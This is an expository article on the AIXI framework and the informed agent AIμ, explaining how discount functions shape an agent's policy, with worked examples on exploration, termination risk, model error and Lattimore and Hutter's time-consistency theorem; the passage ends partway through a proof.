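# Studying discounting with an informed AIXI agent: what a known environment shows about an agent's policy

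## AIXI, the informed agent and the discount function

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment while acting in it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act well from numerical rewards. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it serves as a reference point by defining precisely how a rational agent would behave if it had unlimited computation and assumed almost nothing about its surroundings.

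The informed agent AIμ (μ is the Greek letter mu) is a simpler relative of AIXI that knows its environment from the start. It has nothing to learn, so it only plans. Its plans depend on the environment and the discount function, which sets how much a reward counts depending on when it arrives.

### Agents, environments and histories

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ from the environment. The percept consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history h consists of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) illustrates these terms with a robot, and a robot that cleans a flat works equally well as an example. Its actions are commands to its motors and brushes, and its observations are readings from its camera and bump sensors. The reward might come from an owner who presses a button or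 from a module that weighs the dust. The history is the complete log since the robot was first switched on.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives a probability for each percept, for every possible history and action. The letter μ stands for the true environment and ν for any environment. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible sequence of actions and percepts.

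In general the agent needs the whole history, because something that happened long ago may still matter. A history only grows, so no history occurs twice. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that if complete histories are the states of the system, each state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime. The agent then never returns to the same situation, so we cannot ask whether it behaves the same way each time.

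That question makes sense in a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment in which the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest observation, called the state, and the current action. A chess position is close to being a state in this sense, but a single frame of a video game usually is not, because it does not show which way the ball is moving. Leike notes that most Atari 2600 games become MDPs once each percept combines the last four frames.

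### Value, and how to maximise it

The agent's aim is to collect reward over time, and the value of a policy measures how well it can expect to do:

V(π, μ, h) = E( γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h )

Here rₜ is the reward at the current step, rₜ₊₁ the reward one step later, and so on without end. Each γ is the discount function's weight for the reward at that step. E is the expectation, the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability when policy π acts in environment μ. The bar and the h limit the average to futures that continue the actual history.

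*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) uses the formula in this form. Leike divides it by the sum of the current and future discount weights, Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever every reward is. At any given step, every policy's value is divided by the same number, so the best policy doesn't change.

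The sum the agent maximises has to include future rewards. Hutter's 2003 article gives the example of a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 only when it wins a game. If it maximised only the next reward, nearly every move would look equally good to it, and it would play very badly.

An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds, whatever the history. Finding one by comparing whole policies would be hopeless, but there is a recursive way to do it, known as expectimax. Write V* for the best achievable value. Then

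V*(μ, h) = max over aₜ of Σ over eₜ of μ(eₜ | h, aₜ) · ( γₜrₜ + V*(μ, h aₜ eₜ) )

For each action, the agent takes every percept that could follow, adds its weighted reward to the best value achievable afterwards, and averages these sums using the probabilities in μ. It then picks the action with the highest average. The V* on the right expands in the same way, so the calculation alternates between maximising over the agent's actions and averaging over the environment's responses.

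Two steps are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the cleaning robot can either "sweep" or "move". Moving once takes it to the next room, and moving again takes it to its charging dock. The numbers are invented.

| First action | Percept | Probability | Reward now | Reward if it then sweeps | Reward if it then moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | much dust | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sweep | little dust | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
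| Move | next room dirty | 1/2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Move | next room clean | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The calculation starts from the last step. After a first sweep, the best second action is to sweep again, for a reward of 1. If the agent has moved to the next room instead, the best second action is to sweep if that room is dirty, for a reward of 10, or to go on to the dock if it is clean, for a reward of 2.

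Averaged over the percepts, sweeping first yields (4 + 2)/2 = 3 at once and 1 later, while moving first yields nothing at once and (10 + 2)/2 = 6 later. If the first reward has weight 1 and the second 0.9, sweeping is worth 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 and moving is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the robot moves.

The order of the operations matters. If the robot had to choose its second action before seeing the next room, the better choice would be to sweep, with an average reward of (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and a discounted value of 4.5. This value is 0.9 less than if it could see the room before choosing.

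The method is simple but requires a lot of computation. With two actions and two percepts per step, a tree ten steps deep has 4¹⁰ branches, a little over a million, so practical implementations sample the tree instead of enumerating it.

### From the known environment to the unknown one

So far the robot has known that the next room is dirty with probability one half. An agent that does not know its environment needs something else to put in the place of μ. The Bayesian answer is to take a collection of candidate environments, give each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), and predict with the weighted average of them all. This average is the Bayes mixture, written ξ (the Greek letter xi):

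ξ(e | h, a) = Σ over ν of w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it. A candidate therefore gains weight when it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did.

For example, two candidates might differ only in the next room, which is dirty with probability 0.9 in ν₁ and 0.1 in ν₂. With equal starting weights, the mixture probability of dirt is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the robot faces the same tree as above and moves. If it then finds dirt, the weight of ν₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9.

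AIξ is the agent that maximises value in the mixture. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes AIXI as the special case with the widest collection of candidate environments. The collection contains every computable environment and, for technical reasons, some that may stop producing percepts. Each environment ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

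*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the name AIXI for the optimal policy in a mixture over any countable class of environments, whereas Hutter's AIXI uses the class of all computable environments. This universal mixture makes Hutter's AIXI incomputable.

Replacing ξ with the true environment μ in AIXI's definition gives the agent AIμ. The rewards, the discount weights and the alternation of maximum and average do not change. Aslanides calls AIμ the informed agent in *AIXIjs*, a web-based platform for demonstrating such agents.

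In the example with weight 0.9, the informed agent AIμ values moving in ν₁ at 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) = 8.28 and sweeping at 3.9, so it moves. In ν₂, moving is worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) = 2.52, so it sweeps. The agent with the mixture moves in both cases. Its choice is sensible given what it knows, but if ν₂ is the true environment, its expected value is 2.52, compared with 3.9 for AIμ.

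Hutter presents AIμ first and derives AIXI from it. In the 2000 paper, he begins with an agent for a known environment, says there is nothing new in it, and describes it as "the essence of sequential decision theory". He then replaces μ by ξ to handle an unknown environment. The 2003 article follows the same order, moving from a known deterministic environment to a known probabilistic one before making the substitution that yields AIXI. AIμ is optimal by construction because it is defined to maximise value in μ, whereas Hutter has to argue that AIXI is optimal, partly on the grounds that the predictions of ξ converge to those of μ along the history that actually unfolds.

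Given the same discount function, no policy can have a higher value in μ than AIμ. Lamont and colleagues therefore describe AIμ's main purpose as providing a theoretical upper bound on performance. Any learner can fall far short of this bound. Hutter's 2003 article describes two environments in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. The environments differ only in which action leads to which reward. An agent that knows which environment it is in collects the full reward, but whatever first action a learner takes, it collects nothing in one of the two environments.

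### What discounting is for

The first reason to weight rewards by γ is that an unweighted sum of rewards over an unlimited future can be infinite. A policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 1/2 at every step would both have infinite value, so the formula could not rank them. Leike therefore requires the weights to be non-negative and to have a finite sum. Together with bounded rewards and finite sets of actions and percepts, this guarantees that an optimal policy exists in every environment.

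Letting a finite lifetime grow without limit does not solve the problem, as another of Hutter's examples shows. Suppose an agent can earn l days of holiday by first working for √l days, and only holidays carry reward. With a known lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. A longer lifetime makes it worthwhile to work longer before stopping. As the lifetime goes to infinity, the start of the holiday is postponed indefinitely, and the agent works every day for a total reward of 0, the worst possible result. Hutter stresses that AIμ fails here too. More learning would not help, because the agent already knows the rules perfectly and fails because of how it weighs future rewards.

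The second reason for discounting is that an agent's designer may prefer good results soon, and discount weights specify how much a delay should reduce a reward's value. The standard choice is geometric discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor g, between 0 and 1, so that γₖ = gᵏ. Counted from the present, the weights are 1, g, g², and so on, and they add up to 1/(1 − g). With g = 0.9 the total is 10, so a steady reward of 1 is worth 10 and a steady reward of 1/2 is worth 5. The discounted sum therefore ranks the larger reward higher, which the plain sum could not do. Hutter points out that g can be read as the probability that the agent survives each step, which makes gᵏ the probability that it is still there to collect a reward k steps later.

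A geometric discount also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. This is commonly measured by the effective horizon, the number of steps that carry most of the remaining weight. The first H steps carry a share 1 − gᴴ of that weight. Reaching half takes 1 step when g = 0.5, 7 steps when g = 0.9 and 69 steps when g = 0.99. Under geometric discounting, these figures are the same at every age of the agent.

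The mathematics does not determine the right value for the discount factor g. Hutter objects that any such factor introduces an arbitrary time scale of roughly 1/(1 − g) steps, and he calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the AIXI model. Everything else in the model follows from the universal mixture and from maximising value.

The choice of discount affects the robot's behaviour even in the two-step tree. With the original probabilities of one half, sweeping first is worth 3 + g and moving first is worth 6g, so the two are equal at g = 0.6. At g = 0.9 the robot moves first. At g = 0.5 sweeping first is worth 3.5 and moving first 3.0, so it stays and sweeps. The flat, the probabilities, the rewards and the robot's knowledge of them are the same in both cases. Lamont and colleagues chose AIμ for their 2017 experiment to see how an agent's behaviour changes when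 only the discount changes. They used a slightly larger environment and several kinds of discount.

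## Why knowing the environment separates discounting from learning

Lamont and colleagues give their reasons for using AIμ to "isolate the effect of discounting" in a few lines, which are easier to check when written out as steps:

1. What an agent does after a given history depends on its model of the environment, its discount function and its planner, the procedure that turns the other two into an action.
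2. AIμ's model is the true environment μ, whichever discount function it uses.
3. The planner finds the best action, or comes close enough that its errors do not change the choice.
4. If two runs of AIμ in the same environment differ only in the discount function, and the agent acts differently, the discount function is responsible.

Step 1 follows from the value formula, which contains no other factors. Rewards belong to the environment because they arrive as part of the percepts. Step 2 is true by definition. Step 3 can fail in practice because a computer has to approximate the planning. Lamont and colleagues suspect that their tree search caused some erratic behaviour at g = 0.5.

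For an agent that learns, step 2 would be false even if it began every run with the same beliefs. The discount function influences the agent's actions, the actions influence its percepts, and the agent builds its model from those percepts. An experimenter who changes the discount therefore changes the model as well, and cannot tell which of the two altered the behaviour. AIμ avoids this problem because its model never changes.

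Studying an agent that knows its environment can also isolate causes of behaviour other than discounting. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied environments that may stop producing percepts, which they interpret as the agent's death. They proved that AIμ avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when rewards are negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour, which doesn't happen in environments where death is impossible. Because AIμ has no false beliefs, they could attribute the reversal to the possibility of death alone.

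### A choice between two arms

A small example shows how differently the two agents can respond to a discount. At every step, an agent chooses between two slot machines, or "arms". The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown arm gives either always 1 or always 0, with equal odds, and a single try reveals which. The discount is geometric with factor g.

The informed agent knows the unknown arm's reward. If the reward is 1, taking that arm forever is worth 1/(1 − g), compared with 0.6/(1 − g) for the safe arm. If the reward is 0, the safe arm is better by 0.6 at every step. In either case, one arm gives more reward at every step, so the informed agent's choice doesn't depend on the discount factor.

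The learner knows only the odds, so it has to compare expected values. Always taking the safe arm is worth 0.6/(1 − g). If the learner tries the unknown arm, half the time it gets a reward of 1 and stays, for a total of 1/(1 − g). The other half of the time it gets nothing and returns to the safe arm from the next step on, for a total of 0.6g/(1 − g). The average of these two totals is (0.5 + 0.3g)/(1 − g), which exceeds the value of the safe arm when g is greater than 1/3.

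| Discount factor g | Learner, always safe | Learner, tries the unknown arm | Informed agent, average of both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 6.00 | 7.70 | 8.00 |

Trying the unknown arm lowers the learner's average reward by 0.1 at the first step (0.5 instead of 0.6) and raises it by 0.2 at every later step (0.8 instead of 0.6). The discount function determines whether the later gains outweigh the immediate loss, and so it sets the value of information. A learner with g below 1/3 never learns the unknown arm's reward, because taking the safe arm teaches it nothing about the other one and it faces the same comparison at every step.

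More patience doesn't remove the problem, because for any g below 1, some safe arm is good enough to keep the learner from ever trying the other. If the safe arm pays s, with s between 0.5 and 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2 − 1/s, which is about 0.89 for s = 0.9 and about 0.99 for s = 0.99. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) cites the general result that under any geometric discount, an agent that plans perfectly on its beliefs can get stuck with the worse arm. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) explains that beyond a certain point such an agent has no incentive to explore, since the benefit of knowing more comes too far in the future.

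A discount that depends on the agent's age can also affect when the learner explores. Suppose s = 0.9 and the reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), one of Hutter's examples. The weights after step T add up to 1/(T + 1). On average, trying the unknown arm at step T loses 0.4 at that step and gains 0.05 at each later one, so the discounted net gain is 0.05/(T + 1) − 0.4/(T(T + 1)), or 0.05(T − 8)/(T(T + 1)). This is negative before step 8 and largest at steps 16 and 17, which tie. The learner therefore takes the safe arm for at least fifteen steps before trying the other. The informed agent, with the same discount, takes the better arm from the first step.

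The effect also appears in harder tasks. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that counts only reward with one that also gives credit for informative observations. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two behaved identically, making about two observations on a bandit task (a choice between arms) and about six on a diagnosis task. At 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was higher by 22 percentage points on the bandit task and 7 on the diagnosis task. In a simpler task with a single observation action, both succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor tested. The discount factor seems to matter most when the agent needs several observations before it benefits from them.

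### Revised beliefs and reversed plans

A learner can also appear to abandon its plans. Lattimore and Hutter describe a time-inconsistent agent as one that may keep changing its plan "despite receiving no new information". That condition is hard to check in a learner, which constantly receives new information.

Suppose the learner with g = 0.9 tries the unknown arm, planning to stay with it if the reward is 1. The reward is 0, so the learner returns to the safe arm. Its policy hasn't changed, because the policy specified an action for either reward from the start. But an experimenter who had recorded the plan as "unknown, unknown, unknown" would see the agent deviate from it.

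Lamont and colleagues extract the agent's plan by following the highest-valued action and the most often sampled percept through the search tree, and they record the actions as a string of digits. If the agent's next action differs from the one in the previous step's plan, they count the agent as time-inconsistent. This test is reasonable for their agent, which knows its environment, but if they applied it to a learner, they would often count a discovery as a change of preference.

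This problem also arises in research on people. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer what a simulated person wants from the route she takes to a place to eat. In one case, she takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the short route because she discounts hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate rewards, and knows she would give in. Or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Both explanations fit her route, and Evans and colleagues note that a few actions are often not enough to identify a single set of preferences.

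Economists have tried to measure time inconsistency by asking people to choose in advance and letting them revise the choice later. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that such revisions are weak evidence of inconsistency. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did on the day. Strack and Taubinsky imagine consistent people who each have a 0.2 probability of feeling gorged on the day. If they feel gorged, they prefer the healthy snack by 5 units, and otherwise they prefer the unhealthy one by 1. A week ahead, the healthy snack is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 on average, so they choose it. On the day, the 80% who don't feel gorged switch to the unhealthy snack without having become less patient.

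In Strack and Taubinsky's second example, people divide work between two dates. They plan to split it equally, but when the first date arrives they do only 45% of it on average. Economists describe present focus with a parameter β, where 1 means none and lower values mean that people give extra weight to the present. With the same data and the same assumed cost of effort, Strack and Taubinsky obtain values of β from 0.15, which would mean extreme impatience, to 8.17, which would mean a strong preference for the future. They change only their assumptions about how people's circumstances vary and when people learn of this variation.

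Strack and Taubinsky also prove that, for a broad class of preferences, revisions rule out a consistent agent only if the later ranking of two options is certain to reverse the earlier one. In the version published in 2026, they add that researchers can still identify time inconsistency where they can price the options against something else. Money in the far future might serve, if people's beliefs about its value stay the same between the two choices. This is a partial substitute for AIμ, whose beliefs about the environment's rules all stay the same.

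### A belief in termination acts as a discount

Hutter's reading of g as a probability of survival also works in reverse. If an agent expects to survive each step with probability p and to receive nothing after termination, it weights a reward k steps away by pᵏ, which is a geometric discount. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) gives the continuous-time version, in which a known, constant risk of losing a reward calls for exponential discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada et al., 2019) extends the equivalence to MDPs. A policy has the same value with a discount factor g and no risk of termination as with no discount and a termination risk of 1 − g per step.

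If an agent discounts future reward and also believes it might be terminated at each step, the two factors multiply. In the two-arm example, a learner with g = 0.4 tries the unknown arm if it expects to survive. If it believes it has a 20% chance of being terminated at each step, its combined factor is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, just below 1/3, so it stays with the safe arm. An observer could not tell from its actions alone whether it was impatient or pessimistic about surviving.

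The equivalence holds only if the risk is the same whatever the agent does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example where the risk depends on the action. One action pays 1 safely, while the other pays 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. Always taking the dangerous action halves the chance of each successive payment, so the weights become 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, and the value is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Because the risk steepens the discount for only one action, no change to the discount function could reproduce it.

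A learner's belief about termination also changes with experience. AIXI's mixture includes environments that may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities it assigns to the next percept can sum to less than one. Martin and colleagues read the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying. They prove that this estimate goes to zero along the history the agent experiences, whatever the true risk. On their reading, AIXI would look more patient as it aged, with no change in its discount function. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death, and suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next.

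An uncertain risk can even make a consistent learner look hyperbolic at first. Suppose the learner thinks its survival probability is either 0.5 or 0.9 per step, with equal odds, and has no other discount. It weights a reward one step away by (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70, two steps away by (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53, and three steps away by (0.125 + 0.729)/2 = 0.43. The first step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.70, the second by 0.76 and the third by 0.81. Each step reduces the weight by a smaller proportion than the one before, as it does under hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues, following Sozou, show that one particular distribution of beliefs about the risk gives the hyperbolic formula exactly.

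But the learner keeps to its plans, unlike a hyperbolic discounter. Once it has survived a step, Bayes' rule raises its belief in the safer case to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. Its chance of surviving the next step is now 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.76, which is what its original weights implied for the second step, so its plans don't change. A hyperbolic discounter would apply the steep factor of 0.70 again at every step. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, make this objection to Sozou's model as an explanation of why people abandon their plans. People who update on survival should become more patient as a date approaches, but the people in their examples become less patient.

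AIμ knows the true risk of termination, if there is one. This still combines with the discount, but the risk is the same under every discount function the experimenter tries.

### Errors in a learned model

A learned model is rarely exact, and its errors accumulate over the length of a plan. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, it predicts ten steps in a row correctly with probability 0.60 and fifty with probability 0.08. A learner may therefore do better with a lower discount factor, even if its designer cares a lot about the distant future, because it then relies less on its predictions furthest ahead, which are the worst.

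Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse this by separating two discount factors. The evaluation factor G belongs to the task and determines how good a policy really is. The planning factor g, which may be lower, is the one the agent uses to choose its policy from the estimated model. The planning loss is the value the agent gives up by following that policy instead of the best one, measured in the true environment with factor G and in the worst state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

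loss ≤ R(G − g)/((1 − G)(1 − g)) + (2R/(1 − g)²) · √( log(2SAP/δ) / (2n) )

where R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. P is the number of policies that could be optimal at factor g for some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards.

The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead than the task requires, and it is zero when g equals G. The second is the loss from using an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data, but it grows with g for two reasons. First, the factor 1/(1 − g)² rises from 100 at g = 0.9 to 10,000 at g = 0.99. Second, P rises, because at g = 0 only the immediate reward counts and, barring ties, only one policy can be optimal, while at high g a great many can. More candidates mean a greater risk of overfitting, which here is picking a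 policy that looks good only because of accidents in the data.

The bound is too loose to predict the best factor. With G = 0.99 and g = 0.9, its first term alone is 90R, while no policy can be worth more than 100R. Jiang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an experiment on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. They estimated models from 5 to 50 short runs, planned exactly on those models with various factors, and evaluated the resulting policies with G = 0.99. The best planning factor was on average far below 0.99, and it rose as the data increased. In 2022, *POMRL* also found that the best factor rose with more data, and that it rose when the learner gave more weight to prior knowledge of the true transitions.

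 The planning loss in *POMRL* (2022) fell at the same time.

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that mistrusting a model can produce exactly the same policy as discounting more heavily. Suppose an agent with discount factor g mistrusts its model and plans as if each action had probability ε of sending it to a state picked uniformly at random. The chance of landing in each state after such a jump is the same for every action, so the possibility of a jump adds the same amount to every action's value and doesn't affect the choice. The agent therefore chooses as if it trusted its model fully and had discount factor (1 − ε)g. For example, an agent with g = 0.99 and ε = 1/11 has the same optimal policy as one that trusts its model fully and has g = 0.9.

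Practitioners often treat the discount factor as a setting to tune. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lowering it generally makes deep reinforcement learning more stable, even when the objective contains no discounting. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, under certain conditions, a lower factor amounts to penalizing large value estimates. *AdaGamma* (2026) warns that high factors need reliable long-range estimates, which are hard to get from sparse or noisy data. Planning further ahead can also reduce returns. With the learned model in *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks, and returns on three of them were 8.8% to 85.8% lower at 20 steps than at the usual setting.

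For AIμ with exact planning, the second term in Jiang's bound disappears. Planning with a lower discount factor than the task's can't improve the agent's results, so a change in its behaviour cannot be a hidden correction for a bad model. The planning must be exact because Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in an agent that had a correct model but planned by sampling, where the best search depth increased with the number of samples.

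### Chance in a known environment

An agent can know its environment without knowing what will happen in it. If a fair coin toss decides at every step whether the unknown arm pays 1 or 0, the arm's average payment on the first try is still 0.5, but one payment no longer gives any information about the next. An agent that knows about the coin is uncertain about the outcome of each toss but not about its model, and it takes the safe arm at every discount factor.

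Chance of this kind can still spoil a comparison between discount functions, because two runs can differ when one is lucky, so the experimenter has to average over many runs. It also makes recorded plans unreliable. If the cleaning robot knows that the next room is dirty with probability 0.9, its most likely plan is to move and then sweep. One time in ten, it finds the room clean and goes on to its dock, and a test that compares its actions with the recorded plan counts this as an inconsistency.

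Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that waits for fruit to ripen and changes bushes for good reasons. In a simplified version with invented numbers, raspberries worth 10 ripen on day 2. Blackberries worth 12 ripen on day 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise on day 4. The bird knows all this and discounts geometrically with g = 0.9. On day 0 the raspberries are worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the blackberries are worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 12 + 0.5 × 0.656 × 12 = 9.3, so the bird waits by the blackberries. If they are not ripe on day 1, they are worth 0.729 × 12 = 8.7 and the raspberries are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the bird switches. The bird has followed one consistent policy throughout, though the switch could look like a loss of patience.

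A deterministic environment rules this out. If each action has only one possible result and the agent knows what it is, no percept can surprise it, and it can work out at the start everything its policy will lead to. Lamont and colleagues say on a poster about the same experiment that AIμ removes uncertainty from the model and a deterministic MDP removes chance from the environment. The only randomness left is in the tree search. If the planner is sound, even one departure from an earlier plan is then evidence of a change in preference, which it would not be if the agent were learning or the environment involved chance.

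### What the isolation removes

The main objection to the method is that it also removes one of the ways discounting matters. In the two-arm example, an experimenter who tested only AIμ would find that the discount factor had no effect, but for the learner it determines whether the agent ever discovers the better arm. If the unknown arm gives a reward of 1, a learner with g = 0.3 misses 0.4 of reward at every step, or 400 over a thousand steps, while a learner with g = 0.4 misses none.

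In Lamont and colleagues' argument, "the effect of discounting" therefore has to mean its effect on how an agent trades off rewards it already knows how to get. The argument is sound for that effect, but the same change of discount may affect a learning agent differently, because it can also change how the agent explores. Depending on the environment, the effect on exploration may be larger than the effect on those trade-offs. A learning agent will behave much like AIμ if it has little to find out, but may behave quite differently if it must give up reward to make many observations.

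This is a reason to test both AIμ and a learner. If they run in the same environment with the same discount functions and equally good planners, changes in AIμ's policy show the effect of discounting when there is nothing to learn, and any further changes in the learner's policy must involve its beliefs. In the two-arm example, AIμ's choice never changes, so the learner's switch at g = 1/3 is entirely due to the value of information.

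## Discounts that depend on delay and discounts that keep plans consistent

A discount function can weight a reward by its date or by its delay, the number of steps until it arrives. An agent that weights rewards by date has no reason to revise its plans as time passes, because the dates stay fixed. Weighting by delay often gives an agent a reason to revise its plans, because every delay shrinks with each step. Under geometric discounting, both methods lead to the same choices, so the difference is easy to overlook.

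### Samuelson's model and Strotz's result

The standard model of discounting goes back to a 1937 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who was mainly interested in something else. As Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, explains, Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from different levels of income. He proposed to infer this from how the person spreads spending over time, so he needed an assumption about how people weight the future. He assumed that they maximise

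J = ∫ from 0 to b of U(x) · e^(−πt) dt

where x is the rate of spending at time t, U(x) is the satisfaction it gives, π is a constant discount rate and b is the end of the period. The factor e^(−πt) is the continuous-time form of the geometric weight gᵗ. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. He also noticed that a person who recalculates at every moment, always discounting from that moment, still makes the decisions planned at the start.

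Later authors generalized the formula. Lattimore and Hutter, as well as Lamont and colleagues, attribute to Samuelson a version in which the value at step k is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight of the reward at step t can be any function of the delay t − k. With weights this general, the agent's plan can change when it recalculates.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when discounting makes a person's best plan change as time passes. He considers a person who divides a fixed stock of goods over a period, and he separates two reasons for weighting a future pleasure. Champagne next 26 September might matter to the person because of how far away that day is, or because it is his birthday. A weight that depends only on the date stays the same as the day approaches, while one that depends on the distance changes. If it changes by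 a different proportion from the weights of other days, the best way to divide the stock changes too.

The best plan depends on the proportional rate at which the weight λ falls at each date. A person planning at time 0 uses the rate for a delay of t when considering date t. At a later time τ, that date is only t − τ away, so the person uses the rate for the shorter delay. The two plans agree for every τ only if the rate is the same at all delays, which means that λ(t) = gᵗ for some constant g. Strotz calls this the "harmony case". A person who discounts this way gives 1957 the same weight relative to 1958 whether planning in 1956 or in 1957, and so has no reason to revise the plan.

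### One discount vector for each age

Strotz's person has a single discount function of delay, which moves along with the present. Lattimore and Hutter drop this restriction and give the agent a separate discount vector at every age. The agent's age k is the number of the current step, and d(k, t) is the weight that it gives at age k to the reward at step t. The agent then maximises the expected value of

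d(k, k)·rₖ + d(k, k+1)·rₖ₊₁ + d(k, k+2)·rₖ₊₂ + …

The vectors for all ages, placed side by side as columns, form the discount matrix. This matrix can describe agents that become more farsighted as they grow older, which Samuelson's model rules out. Lattimore and Hutter compare children, who plan at most a few years ahead, with adults, who think about retirement.

A discount matrix is sliding if its weights depend only on the delay, so that d(k, t) = d(1, t − k + 1) for every age k and step t ≥ k. A reward three steps away then has the same weight at age 1 as at age 100.

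A discount matrix is time-consistent if the agent's age never affects which policies are optimal for the remaining steps. More exactly, for any environment, any two ages j and k, and any history that has reached both ages, the same policies must be optimal under the age-j weights and the age-k weights. The condition on histories comes from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), an earlier version of the work. This condition matters because an agent can't revise steps that are already over.

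The definition compares whole policies, so a learner that responds to a discovery as its policy specified is still consistent. The definition also covers every possible environment, so an agent with an inconsistent discount may never change its plans in its own environment.

### The characterisation theorem

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount matrix is time-consistent if and only if, for each age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

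d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every step t ≥ k.

As the agent grows older, the remaining weights must keep the same proportions, though they may all be multiplied by a common factor. Strotz had stated the same condition for a single function that shifts with time. The new theorem extends it to vectors that can differ in any way from one age to the next.

As a check on the condition, the table compares the weights at ages 1 and 2 for geometric discounting with g = 0.5 and for hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1 and β = 1.

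| Step of the reward | Geometric, age 1 | Geometric, age 2 | Factor | Hyperbolic, age 1 | Hyperbolic, age 2 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 1.33 |

The geometric weights all double, so the agent's choices stay the same. The hyperbolic weight doubles for the nearest reward but grows by only a third for the furthest, so the nearest reward's weight increases relative to the others.

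One direction of the proof is short. If the weight of every remaining reward at age k is αₖ times its weight at age 1, then the value of every policy from that point on is also αₖ times its value under the age-1 weights. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. This argument uses only expected rewards, so it holds for a learner that maximises value in a mixture as well as for the informed agent.

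To prove the converse, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment with a single decision. At step k, the agent chooses between a path that pays only r at step t₁ and a path that pays only 1 at a later step t₂. The agent prefers the early reward if r times the weight of step t₁ is greater than the weight of step t₂, that is, if r is greater than the later weight divided by the earlier one.

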